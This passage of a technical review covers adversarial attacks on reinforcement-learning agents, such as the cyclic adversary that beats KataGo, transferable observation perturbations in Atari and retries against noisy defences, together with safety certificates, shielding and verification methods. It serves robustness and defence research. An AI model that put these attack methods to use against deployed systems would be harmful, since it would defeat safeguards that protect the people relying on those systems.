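| Ordinary self-play with extra training time | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, a defence against small observation changes | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting situations | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The ordinary policy already scored very poorly under random changes to the kitchen, and deliberately chosen changes cut that score by more than half. Training with varied starts raised the score under chosen changes about sevenfold, but that policy still scored a third lower under chosen changes than under random ones.

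The training set combined five starts from the attack, five random starts and the standard kitchen, so the result supports varied practice but can't show that random variation alone would be enough. Wang and Liu's own method first trains the policy to behave in altered kitchens much as it does in the normal one, then continues reinforcement learning from the same mixture of starts. This method did better still, although deliberately chosen changes remained more harmful than random ones. The scores measure soup delivered, so they don't translate directly into failure probabilities.

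### Trying again

If an attack succeeds with probability $s$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

An attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance ($1-0.8^{10}$) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the defender would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about 0.5%.

Noise can make a policy easier to exploit when an opponent can retry attacks. Suppose an opponent has 100 different attacks, and 20 of them always work against a deterministic policy while the rest never do. Trying each attack ten times still gives 20 successful attacks. Now suppose that against a noisy policy, every attempt has an independent 20% chance of working. The average success rate for a single attempt is the same, but after ten attempts each, about 89 of the 100 attacks will have worked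 at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports this effect for machine-learning defences in general and recommends avoiding randomness in them wherever possible.

I wouldn't conclude that a deterministic policy is safer.

An opponent that has found one of the 20 working attacks can win every time without noise, but only one time in five with it. Noise therefore helps most against an opponent who knows the flaw but gets a single attempt, and least against one who can easily try again after failing. Someone attacking a game-playing program can start another game, but someone trying to make a car crash may not get a second chance.

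### A weak player that beats KataGo

The best-known evidence about opponents who react at every step comes from Go, a deterministic game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

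The researchers trained adversaries by playing them against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against KataGo with that rule.

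The new adversary found what the researchers call the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary surrounds from outside and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

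These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

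The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by creating a situation that rarely comes up in normal games, so KataGo can have an excellent average record and still be highly exploitable. That situation, in which KataGo has a large ring of stones and the opponent is surrounding it, is also a good example of a loose condition.

KataGo's play is partly random because it samples each move from a distribution that favours the moves it searched most, and because the search itself involves chance. Wang and colleagues note that even an adversary with a perfect copy of the search may therefore mispredict KataGo's next move. The attack still won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The researchers didn't vary the amount of randomness, so their results can't show how much more would have been needed to stop the attack, or how much that would have weakened KataGo's play.

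The attack does not depend on one exact sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by people outside the team. Without retraining, the computer adversary also beat two other strong programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even a 6% win rate matters if the adversary can retry. At that rate, it would have a 92% chance of winning at least one of 40 independent games against Leela Zero.

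Gleave and colleagues had developed similar attacks in 2020, training adversaries against simulated humanoids that had learned by playing against themselves. According to Wang and colleagues, an adversary in such environments can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. Those victims were well below human ability, so Wang and colleagues chose a superhuman program instead.

### Three defences and their new attackers

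Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of defending Go programs. None of them was noise.

The first defence, which KataGo's developers had already begun using, was to start a small share of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, the researchers trained a new program from scratch using a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from the usual type of neural network.

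Newly trained adversaries attacked each defence. The figure for the December 2023 network at the highest search budget comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Win rate with less search | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 65% (4,096 visits) | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | not given | 56% |
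| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% (512 visits) | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% |

The two figures for the nine-round defence come from different adversaries. One was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defences did make some attacks harder. KataGo's December 2023 network never lost to the original cyclic adversary, and testing against that adversary alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. The new adversaries mostly used variants of the same attack, though one used an unrelated attack that makes KataGo give away two stones needlessly.

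These results are indirect evidence about noise. They show that a defence can completely stop one attack without removing the weakness behind it. Noise could easily do the same by disrupting an attack that was designed without it. A fair test would train a new opponent with the noise present. Neither Go study did this, and a limited search found no later study that did.

More recent work has also searched for exploits, but without isolating the effect of noise. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations in which a policy plays badly and does not need to train an opponent. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents repeatedly revised attacks on robot software while another agent revised its defences. The vehicle reached the goal in 18 of 40 simulated driving matches; 16 ran out of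 time and 6 ended in a collision. The humanoid experiments repeated each match three times and also ran every attack without the defence, which makes it easier to tell a successful defence from an attack that never worked.

### Directions that random noise rarely finds

An opponent can choose disturbances that corrupt what the policy sees. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, compared such disturbances with random noise of the same size in Atari games. A "high-sensitivity direction" is a pattern of small pixel changes that greatly reduces a policy's score, while random changes of the same size hardly affect it.

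A simplified policy shows how both can be true. Suppose the policy gives each action $a$ the score $\langle w_a,s\rangle$, a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in its observation $s$, and takes the action with the highest score. A shift of length $\kappa$ in the direction of $w_b$ raises the score of action $b$ by $\kappa\lVert w_b\rVert$. A random shift of the same length typically changes it by about $\kappa\lVert w_b\rVert/\sqrt d$. For an observation of four 84 × 84 images, $d$ is 28,224 and the random shift has about 1/168 of the effect.

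Korkmaz calculated a sensitive direction from one randomly chosen state, then added the same shift along it to every observation in a different episode. The table gives the damage as a percentage, where 0 is the policy's normal score and 100 is the score from choosing the worst action every time.

| Game | Random noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
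| BankHeist | 7.8 | 76.4 | 49.6 |
| RoadRunner | 2.7 | 96.1 | 81.6 |
| JamesBond | 3.8 | 61.2 | 91.0 |
| CrazyClimber | 5.4 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| TimePilot | 3.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Pong | 4.5 | 100.0 | 94.6 |

The opponent therefore doesn't need to react at every step or even to have studied the game it attacks. But the results depended on how Korkmaz calculated the direction. With another standard method, a direction calculated from the same game did only 11.8% damage in BankHeist and 1.9% in JamesBond. Each figure is an average over just ten episodes.

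Some policies were adversarially trained, meaning they were exposed to deliberately harmful observation changes while learning. Changing observations along directions calculated from ordinary policies still did 39.7% damage to the adversarially trained policy in RoadRunner, 75.8% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong. Random noise did at most 6.1% damage.

A policy that copes well with random observation noise may still be very easy to attack. Adding such noise as a defence is also unlikely to cancel the opponent's shift to the observations, because very little of the noise lies along the direction to which the policy is sensitive. Noise strong enough to cancel the shift would probably hide the information the policy needs. Training with random noise might make policies less sensitive, but Korkmaz did not test that.

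Noise in the actions could help in some cases. In CrazyClimber, the shift pushed the policy towards one action so consistently that the agent got stuck in a state where almost any other action would have freed it. An occasional random action might get the agent unstuck, as in the gridworld.

Korkmaz (2023) later found, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, that ordinary changes to the picture could be harmful even when chosen without any information about the policy. These included a slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, blurring, and a change in brightness. In BankHeist, each did at least 96% damage, about as much as a disturbance calculated from the policy itself. Adversarially trained policies were often more fragile than ordinary ones. Over one range of brightness changes, they failed completely while the ordinary policy was almost unaffected.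 Blurring in BankHeist was an exception, where one adversarially trained policy lost almost nothing and the ordinary one lost nearly everything.

These alterations change many pixels in a coordinated way, which independent noise on each pixel almost never does. A tester has to rotate the picture to find out whether a camera-based policy will still work when the camera is slightly crooked.

### When the attack needs precise timing

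Noise does protect a policy if the opponent has no time to recover from a disturbance. In the ten-move trap, the opponent who repeats spoiled moves was so successful because it had five to spare. Its chance of success falls quickly as the deadline gets tighter:

| Moves available | Chance of completing ten good moves |
|---|---|
| 15 | 99.8% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 11 | 70% |
| 10 | 35% |

With exactly ten moves, reacting is no better than replaying a fixed sequence. The noise then cuts the success rate by almost two thirds, provided it does not make the policy fail more often for other reasons. Retries can make up much of this loss, since four attempts with a 35% chance each give an 82% chance of at least one success.

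The closest evidence comes from the cyclic adversary's defeats. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that it lost to KataGo. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the stones. In some of these cases, the adversary delayed the capture because it modelled KataGo as playing without search and predicted that it would not defend. A reply it had not predicted at that critical moment was enough to make it lose the game.

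The replies surprised the adversary because its model of KataGo was poor, so a better model could remove this protection. In five other positions where the adversary had thrown away a win, it found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. No model can predict truly random replies, but an opponent who knows the replies are random can capture the ring at the first opportunity. Noise gives lasting protection only if no version of the attack works without predicting the replies.

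When attacks on a noisy policy fail, a tester has to check that the noise is the cause, and not a badly designed attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for neural networks, recommends fixing the randomness to a single draw and confirming that the attack works. The tester can then gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls. The guide also recommends designing attacks to work across many random draws, and warns that a moderate number of draws is often enough for this, even when the number of possible draws is enormous.

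## What safety guarantees are possible when the environment is noisy?

A safety guarantee has to cover every case in a stated set, whereas passed tests and failed attacks are evidence only about the cases tried. In a noisy environment, a guarantee is usually a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. How low that limit can be depends on how long the policy has to run and whether the noise has a maximum size.

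### "Never fails" and "rarely fails"

In a deterministic environment, an engineer can try to prove that a policy never fails from a given set of starts. With noise, the usual aim is to prove that it fails with probability at most $\delta$ within $T$ steps. The time limit is often essential. Suppose every step carries at least a probability $c$ of failure, whatever has happened before. Then

$$P(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps}) \ge 1-(1-c)^T,$$

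and the right-hand side approaches 1 as $T$ grows. If $c$ is 0.01%, the policy fails with a probability of at least 1% within 100 steps, 63% within 10,000 steps and 99.995% within 100,000. To keep the risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, the risk per step has to be about one in a million.

Many noise models meet this condition. A random push drawn from a bell curve has no maximum size. If every step adds such a push to the position of a cart on a finite track, every step has some chance of throwing the cart off. Without a time limit, $p(x)=1$ from every start under every policy, so a map of the failure region would be useless.

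A guarantee with no time limit is possible if the risk dies away, for example because the episode ends at a goal or the noise fades as the system settles. If the chance of failure is 1% at the first step and halves at each later step, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%.

### Noise with a maximum size

Bounded noise can allow a policy never to fail at all. Imagine a cart at distance $x$ from the centre of a track that ends at 10 in both directions. At each step the policy halves the distance, and the environment then adds a push $w$:

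$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac12 x_t + w_t.$$

If no push is larger than 1 and the cart starts within 2 of the centre, it stays there forever, because halving a distance of at most 2 leaves at most 1, and the push adds at most 1. This argument uses only the size of the largest push, so it also holds if an opponent picks the pushes. The safe-driving proof described earlier similarly relied on a limit on how hard the car in front could brake.

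For a camera-based policy, the maximum error is hard to know. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple rule steers by those estimates. The researchers measured the network's errors on test images and chose limits that covered a given share of them. They then worked backwards from the runway's edges to find every state from which some sequence of errors within those limits would take the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds.

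The aircraft's starting state was safe when the limits covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors, but unsafe when they covered 99.7%. If each reading independently has a 0.32% chance of falling outside the limits, a series of 100 readings has a 27% chance of including at least one that does. An error outside the limits may do no harm, but the safety proof no longer applies once one occurs.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal also compared their method with random testing, using a rover that steers around obstacles in the dark. They ran 10,000 simulations from each state on a grid, with errors drawn at random from within the limits. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the exact calculation found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

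### A function that bounds the risk

If the noise has no maximum size, or the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful, the proof has to use probabilities. The standard tool is a supermartingale certificate, a function $V$ that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of danger. It has to meet these conditions:

- $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
- $V(x) \ge \lambda$ in every unsafe state.
- In every other state where the episode continues, $V$ does not rise on average: $E[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le V(x)$.

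To obtain the bound, stop the clock when the policy first fails or the episode ends, and after $T$ steps at the latest. Call that step $\tau$. Since $V$ never rises on average before then, its expected value at step $\tau$ is at most $V(x_0)$. In the runs that fail, $V$ is at least $\lambda$, and in all others it is at least 0. Therefore

$$\lambda\,P(\text{failure within } T) \le E[V(x_\tau)] \le V(x_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{failure}) \le \frac{V(x_0)}{\lambda}.$$

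The result does not depend on $T$, so it holds for episodes of any length. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20.

In a small example, an agent starts on square 3 of a corridor with an exit at square 0 and a hole at square 10. At each step it moves one square towards the exit with probability 0.6 and one square away with probability 0.4. The table compares three valid certificates.

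| $V(x)$ | $\lambda$ | Bound on the probability of falling in the hole |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 30% |
| $1.5^x$ | 57.7 | 5.9% |
| $1.5^x-1$ | 56.7 | 4.2% |

The true probability is 4.2%. A weak bound may therefore come from a badly chosen certificate and is not evidence that the policy is unsafe.

If failure is certain in the long run, no certificate of this kind can give a bound below 100%. An engineer can still obtain a bound for a limited time by letting $V$ rise by up to $d$ per step on average, which gives

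$$P(\text{failure within } T) \le \frac{V(x_0)+dT}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the cart on the track starts at the centre and now receives pushes drawn from a standard normal distribution. With $V=x^2$, the average rise is at most 1 per step and $\lambda=100$, so the bound on the probability of failure is 20% after 20 steps and reaches 100%, which makes it useless, after 100. With $V=e^{0.3x^2}$, the average rise is at most 0.59 per step and $\lambda$ is about ten trillion, so the probability of failure within 10,000 steps is below one in a billion, although the cart will certainly leave the track eventually. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives conditions for certificates that can change from one step to the next.

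### Certificates for neural-network policies

Researchers are unlikely to guess a good $V$ for a neural-network policy by hand, so they train a second neural network to serve as $V$. The conditions are easy to check at a sample of states, but they must hold at every state for the proof to work.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) requires $V$ to be at most 1 at the start, to be at least $\beta$ in unsafe states, and to fall strictly on average until the system reaches its goal. If these conditions hold, the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state is at least $1-1/\beta$, so a 95% guarantee needs $\beta=20$. To check the conditions, the method divides the state space into cells and calculates limits on $V$ and its average rate of change that hold everywhere in each cell. The training loss adds up the worst possible violations, and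 if it reaches zero, the conditions hold in every state.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of values that describe the state. These are the averages for one family of test systems, each with a guarantee of 95%:

| Values in the state | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

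An earlier method ran out of memory with three values. Many robots need far more than five, and the simulated humanoid described earlier needs 47 for its starting state alone.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the conditions at randomly sampled states. For a system with ten values in its state, checking a million samples took about a minute and a half and gave a probability of success above 99.999%. However, this figure holds only if the certificate's conditions are true everywhere, and the samples show, with extremely high confidence, that they are true in all but 0.013% of the state space. The Cart Pole policy in the earlier example failed from 0.226% of its starts, and a failure region about a seventeenth that size could lie within the remaining 0.013%.

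The cell method can also train a policy and its certificate together, so that training changes the policy wherever the proof fails. Kong and colleagues did this for a simplified model of the XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. The model's state had three values, and training took about 23 hours. The proof guarantees a safe transition with at least 95% probability, and the policy succeeded in every simulation. Unlike the training with random braking in the motorway experiment described earlier, this method does not finish until it has dealt with every cell.

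### Salvaging a guarantee after a local change

A safety certificate applies to one policy in one environment. If the floor becomes slippery in one room of a warehouse, the certificate for the warehouse's robot may no longer hold, even if the robot rarely enters that room.

Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, found a quick way to save part of the guarantee. They treat every state where the environment may have changed as if it were unsafe. The old certificate already limits the chance of reaching those states, because that chance depends only on what happens before the robot gets there. If the original guarantee was a success probability of at least $\rho$, and $m$ is the lowest value of the certificate in the changed area, the new guarantee is

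$$\min\left(\rho,\ 1-\frac1m\right),$$

provided that $m$ is at least 1. The formula requires no knowledge of what has changed in the area. The floor might be slightly slippery, or the robot might get stuck there forever.

In one example, a simulated robot crossed a warehouse by combining policies that each covered the move between two neighbouring rooms. One of these policies had a guaranteed success probability of 88%. After an unknown change in a nearby room, where the lowest value of the certificate was about 3.3, that guarantee fell to 70%. The robot's planned route went through the changed room, so the guarantee for that route fell to zero. The software then found a detour with a guarantee of at least 33%, without any retraining.

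Lutz and colleagues compared this with training new certificates from scratch under the assumption that the robot would get stuck in the changed area. That training took about 15 minutes per task, roughly a thousand times as long as their method. Across seven possible changes, the guarantee for the whole journey averaged 38% with their method, 42% with refined old certificates, and 20% with new ones. When the change was in a room next to the destination, their method averaged only 24%, compared with 40% for refinement. Some of the old certificates had needlessly low values in those rooms.

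The method helps only with local changes. If someone adds action noise everywhere, the changed area includes the starting states, where the certificate is at most 1. The formula then gives no guarantee, however weak the noise, and the engineer needs a new proof.

### Grouping states to calculate the risk

Another approach is to replace the infinitely many states with a finite number of groups and calculate the risk for each group. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Cart Pole and a pendulum. In their version, the environment executed each chosen action twice with probability 0.2. The calculation has four steps:

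1. Divide the possible starts into boxes, each with a range for every value in the state.
2. Split each box until the neural network takes the same action everywhere in each piece.
3. For each piece and each random outcome, calculate a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat up to the time limit, then calculate the highest probability of failure from each starting box.

The new boxes are usually larger than necessary, so the calculated risk can be higher than $p(x)$ but never lower. This gives a map of upper limits on $p(x)$, and any area where the limit is below a chosen threshold is certainly outside the failure region. Splitting the riskiest boxes further makes the limits more precise.

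Bacci and Parker could look only seven steps ahead, even though their networks were small, with three layers of 64 neurons. A standard Cart Pole episode can last 500 steps. Even over seven steps, the pendulum required up to 225,000 boxes, and the runs for the two tasks took about 50 and 30 minutes.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, removed the time limit for tasks with a finite but enormous number of states. They group states by their answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether $x+y \le 1$. They start with only one question, whether the state is unsafe. If the probability of failure in the grouped model is too high, the software looks for real paths that lead to failure with that probability. If it finds them, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the high probability may come from treating different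 states as one, so the software adds a question that separates them and tries again.

The tasks involved stacking blocks that sometimes fall onto the table, sliding tiles in a puzzle, and transporting packages that might fall. The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Within a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the method finished 16 of 32 cases. General-purpose probabilistic checkers, which are not designed for neural networks, finished only one.

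In the safest case in their experiment, Vinzent and colleagues proved that a block-stacking policy's worst-case probability of failure was between 17% and 19%. In 10 of the 16 completed cases, the worst-case probability of failure was at least 95%. These figures are for the worst permitted start and the worst resolution of anything the model leaves open, so average failure rates could be much lower. Verification is also useful for unsafe policies, because it can prove that a serious failure exists even when nobody knows where to look.

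### Adding noise to observations on purpose

In all these methods, noise makes the proof harder, but policy smoothing uses it as part of the proof. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) add a random number from a bell curve to every value the policy observes at every step. They then ask how much damage an opponent could do by changing the observations further.

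Let $p$ be the probability that the smoothed policy succeeds without an opponent, where success might mean that its total reward exceeds some threshold. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the added noise. If the opponent's changes have a total size of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(\text{success under attack}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole episode. With $p=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=\sigma$, the formula gives $\Phi(2.33-1)$, or 0.91, so the policy succeeds at least 91% of the time against any opponent whose changes have a total size of at most $\varepsilon$.

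This budget is small for a long episode. An opponent who spreads $\varepsilon=\sigma$ evenly over 500 steps can change each observation by only $0.045\sigma$. But the opponent can instead use the whole budget at one critical moment. Earlier methods were designed to prove that no action would change under attack, and their guarantee for the whole episode failed if even one did. Policy smoothing allows actions to change as long as the final result is good enough.

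The formula is the same as the earlier one for noisy starts, but it is harder to prove for a whole episode. This is because a start receives only one random displacement, whereas during an episode an opponent can watch how the policy responds to the noise so far and adapt its next change. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an opponent can do no more damage than in the worst case where it uses its whole budget on one number at the first step. They also construct an environment where an attack reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions. In Cart Pole and the Atari game Pong, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward undefended policies obtained under a practical attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to bounds on the average total reward when an opponent changes observations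 or actions.

The guarantee assumes that the opponent can change what the policy sees but not the true state, and that the episode ends after a finite number of steps. The value of $p$ must also describe the policy with the noise on, and testers normally estimate it from repeated runs.

The guarantee also depends on which starts those runs used. If testers draw starts at random, $p$ is an average over them. A policy that always fails from 1% of starts and never from the rest has $p=0.99$, but its guarantee of 91% under attack is also an average and doesn't apply to the starts from which it always fails. To get a guarantee for one start, a tester has to measure $p$ from that start.

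More smoothing noise does not always give a better guarantee, because it also makes the task harder. In the CORE-RL experiments, observation noise sharply increased the failure rate of every policy on the task with hazards. Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time with $\sigma=1$ but only 90% of the time with $\sigma=2$. Its guaranteed success rates would be:

| Size of the attack, $\varepsilon$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ |
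|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 91% | 78% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
| 3 | 25% | 41% |

The stronger noise is worth having only against the largest of these attacks.

The formula applies to any outcome, including failure. If the smoothed policy fails 99% of the time from some starting state, it must still fail at least 91% of the time after any change to its observations of total size $\sigma$, even one meant to correct the readings. Smoothing therefore makes a policy's success or failure less sensitive to small changes in its observations. It can certify a policy that already works well with the noise on, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to repair a policy that fails.

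### High scores and broken rules

Many benchmarks use randomness for a different purpose. The Arcade Learning Environment, for example, uses idle actions at the start or sticky actions to prevent memorisation, and researchers then report an average score. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig et al., 2021) checked whether agents with high average scores also behave safely.

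They wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games. The rules ranged from demanding ones, such as never losing a life, to simple ones, such as not firing so often in Assault that the gun overheats. For each rule, they tested seven trained agents from 30 starts, which differed in the number of idle actions before the agent took over. Everything after that was deterministic, so one run from each start covered every possible case.

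The agent obeyed the rule from all 30 starts in only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule. All seven agents broke the same 24 of the 43 rules, including the one about the overheating gun, and there were only four rules that all seven obeyed. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but no learning algorithm produced safe runs even half the time.

In most of the results, an agent either obeyed a rule from every start or broke it from every start. The random starts had therefore not removed these failures or made them occasional. Giacobbe and colleagues' own counts are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that agents mostly obey the rules and that violations are relatively rare. They also chose the rules themselves, and some, such as scoring a strike with every ball in a bowling game, are closer to perfect play than to safety.

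They then added a shield, which is software that tries out possible actions in a copy of the game and blocks any that would lead to a violation within the next few steps. With a five-step shield, the two agents they tested obeyed every rule that depended only on very recent actions. The shield could not help when the mistake came much earlier than the violation. In the bowling game, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. One of the agents still broke 26 rules in every run.

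The shielded agents scored only slightly higher than the original ones. This suggests that training failed to fix the problem because it maximises the average score, which the rule barely affects. Random starts and sticky actions change the situations over which the score is averaged, but they don't add a penalty for breaking the rule.

### When the real noise is different

All the probabilistic guarantees above depend on a description of the noise, and that description may be wrong. In the corridor example, the certificate $1.5^x-1$ gave a bound of 4.2% when the agent moved away from the exit 40% of the time. This is what happens if the true share is different:

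| Steps away from the exit | True probability of falling in the hole |
|---|---|
| 40% | 4.2% |
| 45% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 72% |

An error of five percentage points in the noise triples the risk. The simpler certificate $V(x)=x$ gave a bound of only 30%, but this bound holds as long as the agent moves away from the exit at most half the time. An engineer who is unsure about the noise may prefer the weaker bound.

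In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) developed a systematic way to prove a guarantee for a whole range of noise. They treat each unknown quantity, such as the chance of a slip, as an extra part of the state that never changes, so the certificate can take a different value for each level of noise. In the corridor, this could give the exact risk in every row of the table. Their software can also divide the range into noise levels where the guarantee holds and levels where it does not. So far, they have tested it on simple random walks.

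The method can also construct a policy, but that policy's actions may depend on the noise level. The guarantee then assumes that the policy receives the noise level as an input. A policy without this input needs a separate proof.

Small errors in the model weaken a safety guarantee by a bounded amount when the number of steps is limited. Suppose the true probability of any set of next states differs from the modelled one by at most $\eta$ at every step. If the probability of failure over $T$ steps is at most $\delta$ in the model, it is at most $\delta+T\eta$ in reality. With $\delta=1\%$, $T=500$ and $\eta=0.01\%$, the bound rises from 1% to 6%. With no time limit, an error of the same size can make a policy that never fails in the model certain to fail eventually.

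Bounds based on sampled runs need no model of the noise, but they apply only under the conditions of those runs. Prashant and Easwaran note in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that disturbances make such bounds less informative, as do differences between training and use.

A safety guarantee can fail even if its noise model has the correct average error rate, because the model may be wrong about when errors occur. Suppose an engineer measures that 5% of a cart's pushes go the wrong way, and the pole falls after three wrong pushes in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that any given three pushes all go wrong is 0.0125%. If a sticking motor instead produces the same 5% of wrong pushes always in runs of three, the chance that a run begins at any given step is about 1.7%, more than a hundred times as high. A certificate that assumes independent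 errors would then greatly underestimate the risk of a fall.
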